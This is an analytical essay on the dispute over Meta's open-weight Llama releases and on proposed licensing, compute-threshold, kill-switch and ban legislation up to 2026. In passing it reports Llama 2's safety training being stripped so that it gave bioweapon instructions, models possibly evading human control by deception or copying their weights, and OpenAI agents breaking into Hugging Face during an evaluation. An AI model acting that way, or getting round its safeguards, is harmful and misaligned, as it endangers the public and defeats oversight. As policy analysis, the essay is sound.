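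The letter was also more favorable to open models than its reputation suggests. It acknowledged that they allow research that closed models do not, and that they could help prevent a few corporations from dominating AI. One of its nine questions, about whether Meta had a policy for withholding a model that was highly capable at particular tasks, came close to an argument about future models. Others were about whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API, and whether it had trained LLaMA on its users' personal data.

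Supporters of open models took the letter as a warning. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* quoted experts who feared its effect when Congress had made AI regulation a priority. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach". Within weeks, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* reported plans for a wider release.

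### Llama 2 and the argument at the Senate

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, six weeks after the senators' letter. This time it did not vet the people who wanted the weights, and most businesses could use them for free. Besides the 700-million-user clause and the list of forbidden uses, the licence barred developers from using Llama 2's output to improve competing language models. The Open Source Initiative objected to these terms for reasons unrelated to danger.

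Safety came up on 13 September at a closed forum on AI, to which Senator Chuck Schumer had invited Zuckerberg, Altman, Musk and other technology leaders. Hawley attacked the event as "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age" (Confino, 2023, *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*). He evidently distrusted both Meta's open release and the big companies' influence over regulation.

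One of the guests was Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that criticises the technology industry. Harris said that his team had needed only $800 and a few hours to strip the safety controls from Llama 2, and that the model then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet, according to two people cited in the Press Herald.

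Accounts of the room's reaction differ. One senator remembered the exchange as a rare moment that caught people's attention. Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims*, relaying a March 2024 Politico report, says Zuckerberg found the information with a Google search while people laughed. None of these accounts mentions anyone checking whether the instructions would have worked.

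Harris objected that the model could be gravely misused, which would not require it to escape human control. Zuckerberg's reply about marginal risk would be a good argument if a search engine supplied the same help, but finding a web page on a subject does not prove that the page is as useful as a model that can answer follow-up questions.

Zuckerberg gave a fuller defence in his prepared speech, which Meta published as *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023). He argued that American companies should set the technical standard because other countries were also building open models, and that open models gave individuals and small businesses access to the technology. On safety, he said that outsiders can find and fix the flaws in open software, and that Meta could build safeguards into its models and work with cloud providers to add filters to the versions "most people will actually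 use".

The point about filters is reassuring about ordinary users but does little to answer Harris, because a person trying to make a weapon would choose the version without filters. The comparison with open software is stronger, although a developer who fixes a flaw in a published model cannot make anyone install the new version.

Zuckerberg also told the senators that people at Meta were not "zealots" about openness and that the company did not publish everything. He said it would reconsider if AI systems ever came close to superintelligence. Some of Meta's critics wanted it to reconsider much earlier.

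### Objections to the models that would come next

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks advanced AI could well kill everyone, explained their position in his newsletter *AI #27* (2023) two weeks before the forum. He was unimpressed by Llama 2 and noted that users had removed its safety training within days. He thought that even publishing the weights of GPT-4, a much stronger model, would almost certainly not end the world, though it would make various everyday harms easier, and perhaps some work on biological weapons. He said he would happily accept GPT-4's release in exchange for an enforceable promise that nobody would ever publish anything more powerful.

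Mowshowitz feared that no such promise would follow. He thought publishing a model at GPT-4's level would build support for open release and hasten the publication of a successor capable of real catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he quoted, made the same point after hearing a second-hand report that Meta would publish Llama 3 even if it equalled GPT-4. Yudkowsky wrote that the problem was that companies would keep publishing their models as the technology advanced, "not that GPT-4 kills everyone", and complained that opponents preferred to answer the second, sillier claim.

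So fear of extinction did motivate some of the opposition to Llama 2, but that opposition relied on a prediction about how Meta would behave when the stakes changed. This makes the argument harder to test than the senators'. Zuckerberg responded to it directly by promising to reconsider, but his response was weak because Meta itself would decide when superintelligence was near. His promise offers little reassurance to anyone who thinks the danger could arrive well before then, or without anyone noticing.

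In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues reached a related conclusion but relied less on extinction. They said that current models arguably fell short of the level needed for the most extreme harms, and that openness had so far brought large net benefits for most software and AI. They worried mainly that people might use a later model to build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and treated the risk of models evading monitoring or copying their own weights as more speculative. The paper recommended that developers assess what a model could do after someone else had fine-tuned it, and consider staged release or controlled access for researchers. It asked for a decision about each model and did not call for an end to open release.

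On 29 September, a small group of protesters gathered outside Meta's office in San Francisco. The organiser, Holly Elmore, wanted a pause in the development of the most powerful AI. The protesters accused Meta of "irreversible proliferation", a phrase already used by people who worked on AI policy. Ian Hogarth, who led the British government's taskforce on advanced AI, had shared it a few weeks earlier, adding that the spread of AI capabilities could also be very positive. The slogan refers to the fact that a released model cannot be recalled. That objection applies to present misuse as well as to stronger systems later, so it does not depend on Llama 2 being able to kill everyone. The nearest thing to a reply was Zuckerberg's speech to the senators two weeks before the protest.

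By then Meta was no longer the only company whose releases might draw protest. On 27 September Mistral AI, whose founders included two of LLaMA's creators, had released its first model, Mistral 7B. It used the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use and does not list forbidden purposes. Mistral also published a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, which it acknowledged had no moderation mechanism.

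Paul Röttger, who studies the safety of language models, tried Mistral's model for about 20 minutes and was shocked by how readily it answered malicious requests. He objected to the risk of misuse but said he was excited about open models in general. In its announcement, Mistral had described the instruction-following version as a quick demonstration and said it hoped to work with the community on guardrails. Meta had gone further by training the chat versions of Llama 2 to refuse such requests, although users could undo the training.

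### What became of the releases

No developer withdrew a model because of these objections. Meta tried to remove leaked copies of LLaMA to enforce its licence, but still defended the release. The Stanford group closed a web page but left the code up. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B remained available, and Mistral published the larger Mixtral in December.

Meta continued to release model weights for another year and a half. In July 2024 it published Llama 3.1, whose largest version it described as competitive with GPT-4, and Llama 4 followed in April 2025. Yudkowsky had correctly predicted that Meta would continue, and Mowshowitz had correctly expected that an open model about as strong as GPT-4 would not end the world.

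Meta changed course in April 2026, when it released Muse Spark as a closed model. Zuckerberg had signaled this in July 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. This matches the condition he gave senators in 2023, so it would be unfair to call it an excuse invented later. But a company also has commercial reasons to keep an expensive model to itself, and we can't tell from his statements how much each consideration mattered.

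The campaigns of 2023 are unlikely to have been the direct cause, because Meta answered the senators' letter with a wider release and published two more generations of Llama after the protest. The critics may have helped establish the idea that a sufficiently capable model should stay closed, which Zuckerberg accepted in principle at the forum. Meta still released Muse Glimmer with open weights in August 2026. This mixed policy fits Zuckerberg's statement to the senators three years earlier that "We don’t open source everything."

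## What rules did people who feared catastrophe propose, and how would they have affected open models?

Many critics of Meta's releases worried less about Llama 2 than about the models Meta might publish later. To prevent such a release, a government would need a way to recognise a dangerous model in advance and an official with the power to block it. In 2023 and 2024, several people who feared catastrophe proposed rules for doing this. Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, went furthest in restricting openness, recommending that the authorities consider outlawing publication of the weights of powerful models. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to stop large training runs everywhere, whether or not anyone would publish the results. Most of the others proposed licences for models above some threshold of capability or computing power, and nearly every open model of 2023 would have fallen below it.

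### Licences for the most capable models

In May 2023, Sam Altman suggested to a Senate subcommittee "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. The American Bankruptcy Institute quoted the remark in *OpenAI CEO calls on Government to Regulate AI*. Altman thought computing power would be the easiest way to set the threshold, but he preferred a list of dangerous capabilities. He also said that new rules should not hold back small companies, researchers or open-source projects.

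Within a week he and two colleagues at OpenAI published a short essay, *Governance of superintelligence*, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces. They wanted an international authority, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to inspect and audit any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. Companies and open-source projects below it would need no licences or audits. The essay didn't specify the threshold, but it compared the risks of existing systems to those of other internet technologies, so the exemption evidently covered every open model of the time. It didn't discuss whether anyone could publish the weights of a model above the threshold, though an authority with power over deployment could presumably forbid it. OpenAI later repeated the exemption in *AI progress and recommendations*, which said that most open-source models at about today's level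 should face minimal new burdens.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) developed the idea of licensing in much more detail in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The 24 authors included academics and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and they noted that not all of them necessarily endorsed every claim. They defined a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as evading human control by deception or guiding a non-expert through making a biological weapon. They did not think existing models had reached that level, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. They suggested using the amount of computation used in training as a first test. In a footnote, they set the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications,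 and added that perhaps no model had yet used that much.

Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for regulation. One was the speed with which models spread, and their examples included the leak of LLaMA's weights. They called open release an important public good, but thought it might be prudent to hold back dangerous frontier models until developers could show that deployment was safe, much as security researchers often keep a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. This comparison makes their proposal seem a little less restrictive than it was, because a software company can often fix a flaw within weeks or months, while in 2023 nobody knew when, or whether, anyone would find a safe way to publish the weights of a dangerous model.

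A developer might need a licence before deploying a model widely, much as a drug company needs approval before selling a drug. Wide deployment included open release. A developer might also need a licence before training, because thieves can steal a model before it is deployed. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest work and could be excessive for the systems that existed then. They also warned that regulation can strengthen established companies. Under their scheme, Meta could still have released Llama 2, but the release of a much stronger open model would have depended on how dangerous a regulator judged it to be.

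In September 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework that took less care to exempt anyone. An independent body would license companies developing advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses, such as facial recognition. Companies would have to test models before deployment and report incidents. The senators also wanted people harmed by AI to be able to sue its developers.

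The framework did not mention open models or set a compute threshold, so it is unclear whether Llama 2, a general-purpose model weaker than GPT-4, would have needed a licence. Meta could have handled the paperwork, but a small non-profit such as EleutherAI might have given up.

### Halts and bans

In his TIME article, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted states to track sales of specialised processors and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He did not discuss the publication of weights, but the ceiling would have prevented developers from training and releasing new open models that needed more computing power than it allowed. They could still have released small models, though he wanted to lower the ceiling over the years as training methods improved,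 which would have restricted new open models further.

In March 2024, the consultancy Gladstone AI published a plan that the US State Department had commissioned but did not adopt as policy. It warned that advanced AI could, in the worst case, pose an extinction-level threat. The plan proposed banning the training of models above a certain amount of computation and requiring government permission for models above a lower amount. It was also the only one of these proposals to treat publishing model weights as a potential crime. It advised the authorities to urgently consider a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly with prison sentences.

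A month later the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a draft bill that sorted AI systems by how much concern they raised. Developers of high-concern systems, which at first meant those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, would have needed a permit from a new federal agency. Most open models of the time would not have needed one. A developer wanting to publish a larger model would have had to persuade the agency that it was safe even when outsiders controlled it, which is harder than showing that it is safe behind a company's filters. The draft would also have made developers liable for very large harms and given the government emergency powers to stop dangerous systems. Although neither provision was specific to open models, both would have been much harder on developers who had released their weights.

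### How a rule can block open release without mentioning it

A law that makes developers pay for harm other people do with their models would probably discourage open releases. Suppose a fraudster downloads an open model, fine-tunes it on stolen emails and sells the altered copy to a gang that empties a pension fund. The pensioners sue the original developer, because it is the only party they can find that has any money. A closed developer faces the same law, but it charges its customers, can check who they are and can cut them off. It also knows roughly how many there are, so an insurer can price the risk. The open developer may earn nothing from a copy and doesn't know how many exist, so its lawyers will probably advise against releasing the weights. Legislators can limit this effect by making developers liable only when they were careless, or when their model made a real difference to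 the harm.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed minimum standards under which developers would keep watching for new information about a deployed model, reassess its risks and update its safeguards. An open developer can do the first two by reading the research and repeating its own tests, but updated safeguards reach only the users who choose to install them. No open developer could comply with a law that went further and required records of what each user asked for.

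The same goes for switching a model off. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had been involved in a serious cyber incident, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, and would require the companies to build the technical means to do so.

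A developer could comply with a duty to shut down every copy of a model only by never publishing it. A duty limited to copies under the developer's control would be easy to meet, but downloaded copies would keep running after a shutdown order or the loss of a licence.

Rules about safeguards can be the most restrictive for open models. Tristan Harris's team, for example, said it had stripped Llama 2's safety controls. A regulator who tested the model as Meta released it would have seen it refuse dangerous requests, but the model would have failed a test that required those refusals to survive fine-tuning. A weak model can still pass this stricter test because removing its safeguards unlocks nothing very dangerous, but a strong one fails however carefully its developer has trained it to refuse. Closed developers that sell fine-tuning face some of the same difficulty, though they can inspect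 customers' training examples and reject them.

People who fear catastrophe need not see any of this as a flaw. They would say that if a model could help someone start a pandemic, its developer should not release it without being able to monitor it, correct it and switch it off. That argument is reasonable for a model that dangerous, but the same duties would be hard to justify for a model like Alpaca. Whether the proposals are justified therefore depends heavily on where they set the threshold.

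### What a compute threshold catches

Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before it exists, but a developer knows roughly how much computation it is about to buy. That makes computation a convenient test. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training computation ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token in the training data, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. It then performs about four more per weight to work out how to adjust the model, for a total of about six.

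Llama 2's largest version had 70 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 2 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 70 billion by 2 trillion gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest Llama 3.1 model, released a year later, had 405 billion weights and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, and the same calculation gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Legislators and officials have most often used the two thresholds below.

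| Model | Training computation | Compared with 10²⁵ FLOP | Compared with 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP | about one twelfth | about 1/120 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.8 times as much | 38 per cent |

Neither threshold would have covered Llama 2, but Llama 3.1 is well over the lower threshold and under the higher one. With the same training data, Meta would have needed a model with about 1.07 trillion weights to reach 10²⁶.

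A fixed threshold covers more models every year because developers keep training with more computation. Meta's biggest open model used 45 times as much in 2024 as in 2023, an unusually large jump. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If a developer started with Llama 2's training computation in mid-2023 and increased it fourfold each year, it would cross 10²⁶ FLOP around the end of 2026.

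Whom a compute threshold affects also depends on the price of computation. By the formula, Meta's four Llama 2 models together took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Kapoor and colleagues estimated their cost at around $6 million. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $400 million, so a rule at that level would at first apply only to very rich organisations. That cost halves each time the price of computation halves, so the same rule could eventually apply to a university.

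Better training methods, by contrast, would let equally capable models fall below the threshold. Researchers at Epoch AI also estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. If that rate held, a developer could match a 10²⁶-FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP a little over two years later. Anderljung and colleagues expected this, and wrote that regulators should eventually look at more than computation, since good data and new methods can also produce leading models. A developer can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, as the Stanford group did with Alpaca, and the formula would not include the computation used to train the stronger model.

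Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers large models that are no longer remarkable and misses small ones as capable as those it was meant for. Whether to raise or lower it depends on its purpose. If some level of capability is dangerous whenever anyone reaches it, the threshold should fall as methods improve, and Yudkowsky's ceiling would have done that. A government that wants to supervise only the leading developers has to keep raising the threshold.

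### The proposals of 2026

By 2026 Congress had a wider range of proposals before it, including compulsory testing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to submit their most powerful models to a Department of Energy programme before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This time the senators addressed open models explicitly. The bill's definition of deployment, which Congress.wiki reproduces, includes "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". The threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, as LegisLetter's *S. 2938* notes, so the bill would not have covered Llama 3.1 but would cover a successor that exceeded it, open or closed.

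The FRONTIER Act, which three Republican and three Democratic sponsors introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as referred to committee the same day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) again sets the threshold at 10²⁶. Anyone who deploys a model above it would have to publish a report on the model's intended uses and any assessments of catastrophic risk, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety plan and undergo an annual audit. The largest companies, roughly five according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*, would have to hire a licensed outside body to assess them continuously.

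None of these developers would need permission to publish weights. If a company offered a model as a service and later decided to release the weights, the bill would normally treat the release as a substantial modification and require a new report. Its security rules cover only "nonpublic model weights", so they do not conflict with open release. Developers must report incidents only once they learn of them, so an open developer can comply without monitoring every user. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information available elsewhere in much the same form, which is close to the marginal-risk test the NTIA had adopted.

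Under the bill's tougher emergency powers, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or deployment after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would also cover versions that had been fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, unless the Secretary decided otherwise. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with them. Someone unconnected to the developer who runs an old copy alone does not clearly belong to any of those groups. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes these orders as the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, so the bill would also prevent officials from improvising a ban on those grounds.

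The bill's effect on people who adapt very large open models is less clear. It counts both the original training and later fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶ total. On one reading, a small company that fine-tuned a published model already over the threshold would itself become a frontier developer and have to file a report whenever it released the result. The sponsors may not have intended this, and a regulator could write the detailed rules to avoid it, but it would affect the open-source developers who do most of the work of adapting these models.

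In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz relayed an early reading of the bill that somebody had obtained by asking an AI model. It concluded that the bill would not kill open source but that the regulator could move the thresholds. The regulator could only raise them, which would exempt more models. The bill tells the regulator to take account of gains in efficiency, but forbids lowering the thresholds even if those gains made small models dangerous.

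The FRONTIER Act lets the developer decide whether to publish, except in an emergency. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found that developers had no commonly adopted standards for making that decision. It proposed tiers of openness, with how widely a developer releases a model depending on a rigorous assessment of its risks. Seger and colleagues had recommended something similar in 2023.

The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before public deployment, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported. Los Angeles Times'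 *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

The sponsors' one-page summary does not mention open weights. But *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, in which Sanders and Casar first outlined the plan, defines superintelligence to include a system that "can easily be modified" to match or exceed human abilities. That wording would affect open models more, because anyone can modify them. The announcement that accompanied the bill, which the Orlando Advocate reposted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, omits the phrase and describes superintelligence as exceeding human performance in most domains.

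Some supporters argue that halting frontier training makes a ban on open weights unnecessary. If nobody trains a more dangerous model, nobody can publish one, and people can keep using and adapting the models they already have. Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI systems is consistent with that view. The argument works well for open models far behind the frontier but less well for those close to it, because people can improve existing weights through fine-tuning and better methods, without a training run large enough for the authorities to notice.

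The bill would also restrict some capabilities that AI systems already have. According to Roll Call, it would ban systems with "precursor" characteristics, including the ability to help design biological weapons or to deceive humans. If the new department read that list broadly, it could prohibit some open models that people have already downloaded, and it would then have to decide what to do about the copies.

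## Why did critics say that talk of extinction threatened open models?

Most of the licensing proposals of 2023 would have left existing open models alone, but critics still expected the fear of extinction to end open release. They reasoned that if a model could kill everyone by itself, punishing people who misuse it would not be enough. Governments would have to decide who may build or release it, and somebody would have to be able to monitor it and switch it off afterwards. Nobody can do that with a model whose weights are public, so developers would have to stop publishing weights.

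No critic set out the argument in exactly these steps, though Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, came close. Most of the steps need a further assumption, and the critics disagreed about where the reasoning went wrong.

### Should the law control models or their uses?

On 30 May 2023, the day the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence warning, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a "rogue human" with AI's help was far more likely than a rogue AI to do terrible harm, and could do it much sooner. They also argued that signatories who believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should be shutting down data centres, while those who thought the danger was further off should give more weight to harms that were already happening. They suspected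 that most signatories held the second view.

People can sensibly start work on a distant danger if the preparations take years, so the dilemma is less strict than it looks. Lazar and colleagues themselves wanted some precautions against future risks. They did not mention open models. They objected that the regulation industry leaders had proposed would cement those leaders' power.

Focusing on people who misuse AI, rather than on rogue AI, removes extinction from the argument but leaves most of the case against open weights intact. A criminal who wants an AI's help would rather have a private copy than an account that OpenAI can close.

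Howard (2023) developed his own view six weeks later in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, which began with a critical review of the licensing paper by Anderljung and colleagues. One of that paper's authors helped him sharpen the criticism. He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen and argued that nobody can guarantee it will never be used for harm. A government that insists on such a guarantee therefore has to limit people to a restricted service such as ChatGPT, without access to the model itself. On this reasoning, concern about ordinary misuse is enough to lead to closed models, even if no AI would ever turn on its makers.

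Howard proposed regulating how people use models and leaving development alone. A model only turns some numbers into other numbers, he wrote, so it cannot hurt anyone until somebody connects it to something. He recommended rules for high-risk uses such as medicine, liability for people who misuse AI, and compulsory disclosure when anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. He also wanted better protection for the infrastructure. If criminals could make a pathogen with a benchtop DNA printer, he argued, securing all the printers would be hard, but much easier than restricting all the world's computers. In *Keep Open Source Free!*, Ng (2023) also distinguished a model, which he called technology, from an application that uses it, such as a medical device.

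These rules would work well for a hospital that uses a model to read scans, because inspectors can find the hospital. They can't find an anonymous person who runs a downloaded copy at home. The police may catch that person later, and society accepts punishment after the fact for most frauds, but punishment is of little use after a pandemic. The case for controlling a dangerous model itself therefore depends on the harm being too large or too sudden to deal with afterwards. Extinction would be such a harm, but so would many smaller catastrophes.

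Howard's claim that developing a model cannot be harmful also depends on where development ends and use begins. Laboratories now test models by giving them tools and letting them act. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, according to an August investigation by the evaluation group METR. Howard could count an evaluation as use, but then rules on use would have to apply inside laboratories before release, which is much of what Anderljung and colleagues had asked for.

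Some of his allies were unconvinced too. Surman (2023), president of the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, opposed restrictive licensing in a written submission to the Senate in November 2023. But he advised senators to be sceptical of anyone who wanted to regulate only applications, because some faults, such as bias or making things up, come from the original training, and the original developer is usually best placed to correct them. He did not want to exempt open-source developers from binding rules either, though he thought a small non-profit should not carry the same burden as a large company. Mozilla (2024) later helped organise a letter in which nearly 50 signatories urged the US Commerce Secretary to focus more on applications than on models, so the disagreement was partly about emphasis.

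### Could governments enforce a licence?

In June 2023, the Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan responded to the calls for licensing with the article *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* in their newsletter AI Snake Oil (now AI as Normal Technology).

They argued that the requirement was not feasible because malicious developers would ignore it, and governments could catch them only by watching the data centres where people train models. That would become harder as training became cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard had fallen 44-fold. Falcon, one of the best open language models of the time, had needed 384 processors for 60 days, which Kapoor and Narayanan estimated had cost less than $1 million. At the hourly rents they quoted, from $1.44 to $4.10 a processor, the total would have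 been about $0.8 million to $2.3 million, so their estimate assumes a price near the bottom of the range. But a great many organisations could afford even the higher figure.

However, Falcon was much weaker than the models for which OpenAI wanted to require licences. Howard put the cost of training GPT-4 at perhaps $100 million. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that a licence for only the most powerful models might be more practical, but thought it would "at most, buy a few years of time" before costs fell too far. They meant this as a criticism, but somebody who fears extinction and thinks researchers need time to learn how to control advanced systems could support licensing for exactly that reason.

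Howard thought limits on computation were impossible to enforce even in the short run. Volunteers had already lent their home computers to scientific projects such as SETI@home, which searched for signals from extraterrestrials, and gamers owned more computing power than the AI industry was using. If people could train a large model together over the internet, a government would have to monitor personal computers to stop them. He concluded that only global surveillance and the bombing of data centres could achieve the compliance that Anderljung and colleagues wanted.

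That conclusion is too strong. Few laws achieve complete compliance, and a licensing requirement could have a large effect without it. The open releases in dispute came from companies that published under their own names and wanted attention. Meta, for example, announced Llama 2 eight days after Howard's essay. A government could stop a company like Meta from publishing weights far more easily than it could find a secret training run, and it wouldn't need to inspect anyone's gaming computer.

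Both articles also predicted that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies, which is in tension with the claim that it would stop nobody. The two claims are consistent only if licensing stops universities, start-ups and law-abiding companies but not thieves and hostile governments. Howard believed roughly this. He expected people without access to obtain the weights through bribery, blackmail or hacking, leaving powerful models in the hands of large companies, states and organised crime. But licensing would still reduce the number of people who hold the weights, and its critics did not estimate by how much, or whether limiting the weights to the remaining holders would be more dangerous than letting everyone have them.

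Howard accepted his opponents' assumption about how powerful AI might become, and argued that licensing could then concentrate power in a few hands. If progress levels off, he wrote, licensing will be unnecessary and a bit unfair, but society can live with that. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, the few people with full access to it could become stronger than any state, and customers would see only what those people allowed. He feared a return to something like feudalism, and thought such imbalances of power had rarely ended peacefully.

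The prospect of extremely powerful AI frightened both sides but led them to opposite policies. Howard wanted to spread it widely because he thought most people were not criminals and would use their models to create and protect. That argument is plausible for hacking, where defenders can use the same tools to find weaknesses first, but it is much weaker for a system that nobody can control. If one runaway copy could kill everyone, well-meaning people with other copies would help only if they could stop it in time. Howard's advice not to hurry also relied partly on a forecast that transformative AI had less than a 1 per cent chance of arriving by 2043. That forecast looks much less reliable after three more years of rapid progress.

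Later writers raised more technical doubts about licensing. Some of its supporters compare it to the approval of new drugs, and Carpenter (2024) examined that comparison. He found that simply copying drug regulation would suit advanced AI badly, partly because it is hard to define the product and partly because nobody knows enough about the possible harms to assign probabilities to them. A drug company seeks approval for a particular molecule, but anyone can change an open model after it is approved. However, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that US constitutional protection of free speech may cover model algorithms or outputs to some degree but does not rule out licensing.

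### Which open models would have to close?

Licensing by itself is compatible with open weights. A regulator could test a model once, allow its developer to publish it, and accept that the decision is final. The conflict begins when the regulator also demands assurance about what will happen to the model later. Howard pointed out that an open model could never give the same assurance as a closed one, even if developers had trained both identically on the same data, because anybody can fine-tune the open one. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models with their safeguards deliberately removed.

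Even the worst altered copy of a weak model could do little harm, so the argument from extinction supports closing only those models that would be catastrophic if misused or outside anyone's control. To justify closing open models in general, one must also claim that officials can't tell dangerous models from harmless ones, or won't bother to.

Howard mostly respected this limit and wrote that the licensing proposals were incompatible with open-source "frontier" models. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, did not respect it. In *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*, a statement for a Senate forum on doomsday scenarios, Casado (2023) warned against "AI Doomerism" and followed this with a section titled "Prohibition of Open Source AI". He named no bill that would have prohibited it. He argued that frightening claims based on little or no data would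 produce bad rules, which large companies would exploit, and that the United States would then lose its lead over China.

The critics' argument is a prediction about politics. Panicked legislators may well write broader rules than the danger calls for, and those rules could hurt small developers before anyone corrected them. Ng, who also believed that some people were exaggerating the risks, offered evidence that complicates the prediction. He wrote in November 2023 that the possibility of extinction tended to make senior American officials roll their eyes. By his account, they worried about disinformation, and one faction wanted to keep open models away from foreign adversaries. If he was right, many of the officials in Washington who might have restricted open models had reasons that did not depend on the risk of extinction.

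Some people who fear extinction still do not oppose open models. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, takes a neutral position on open weights and says most AI safety organisations are quietly neutral too. The author takes the danger of superintelligent AI very seriously but estimates that the best open models are about six months behind the best closed ones. If closed models proved controllable and open ones did not, the companies would have those six months to raise the alarm and prepare. The author worries more about criminals, but expects smaller disasters to come first and provoke a government ban without any campaign for one.

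The post may be too relaxed about how orderly this would be. Six months' warning helps only if someone acts on it, and the author admits that the first serious biological attack might not be small. The author also doubts that open weights can last and thinks safety advocates should support otherwise good policies even when they incidentally damage open models. Critics of the extinction framing worried about that kind of damage, whether or not anyone intended it.

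### What supporters expected from openness

On 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley Park summit, supporters of open models published their own short declaration, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. It has more than 1,800 signatories, including LeCun and Pineau of Meta, the chief executive of Mistral AI, an investor from Andreessen Horowitz, and Ng. Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, who had exposed bias in facial recognition, also signed, as did the French minister for digital affairs.

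The signatories called openness "a global priority", the phrase the Center for AI Safety had used about extinction. They acknowledged that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly, but said the same was true of closed models. They said it was "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control could protect against society-wide harm.

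A person could agree with the statement and still want to keep a few very dangerous models closed. The signatories acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open-source AI. Like the warning in May, the statement attracted a broad group partly because it did not take a position on the hardest question.

Those who argued that openness made AI safer mainly compared open models with open-source software, as Zuckerberg had already done before the senators. Casado relied heavily on this comparison, praising the number of people who check open code for flaws. He answered the objection that nobody can read a neural network in the same way by telling the Senate that recent advances had "now solved this problem".

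They had not. Unlike a programmer reading code, someone who opens a file of weights still has to run the model to find out how it behaves. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the response when Andreessen Horowitz made the same claim elsewhere. Neel Nanda, who leads research at Google DeepMind on the inner workings of models, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false, and Casado later admitted that it was. The website belongs to campaigners on the other side, but researchers agreed with them on this point.

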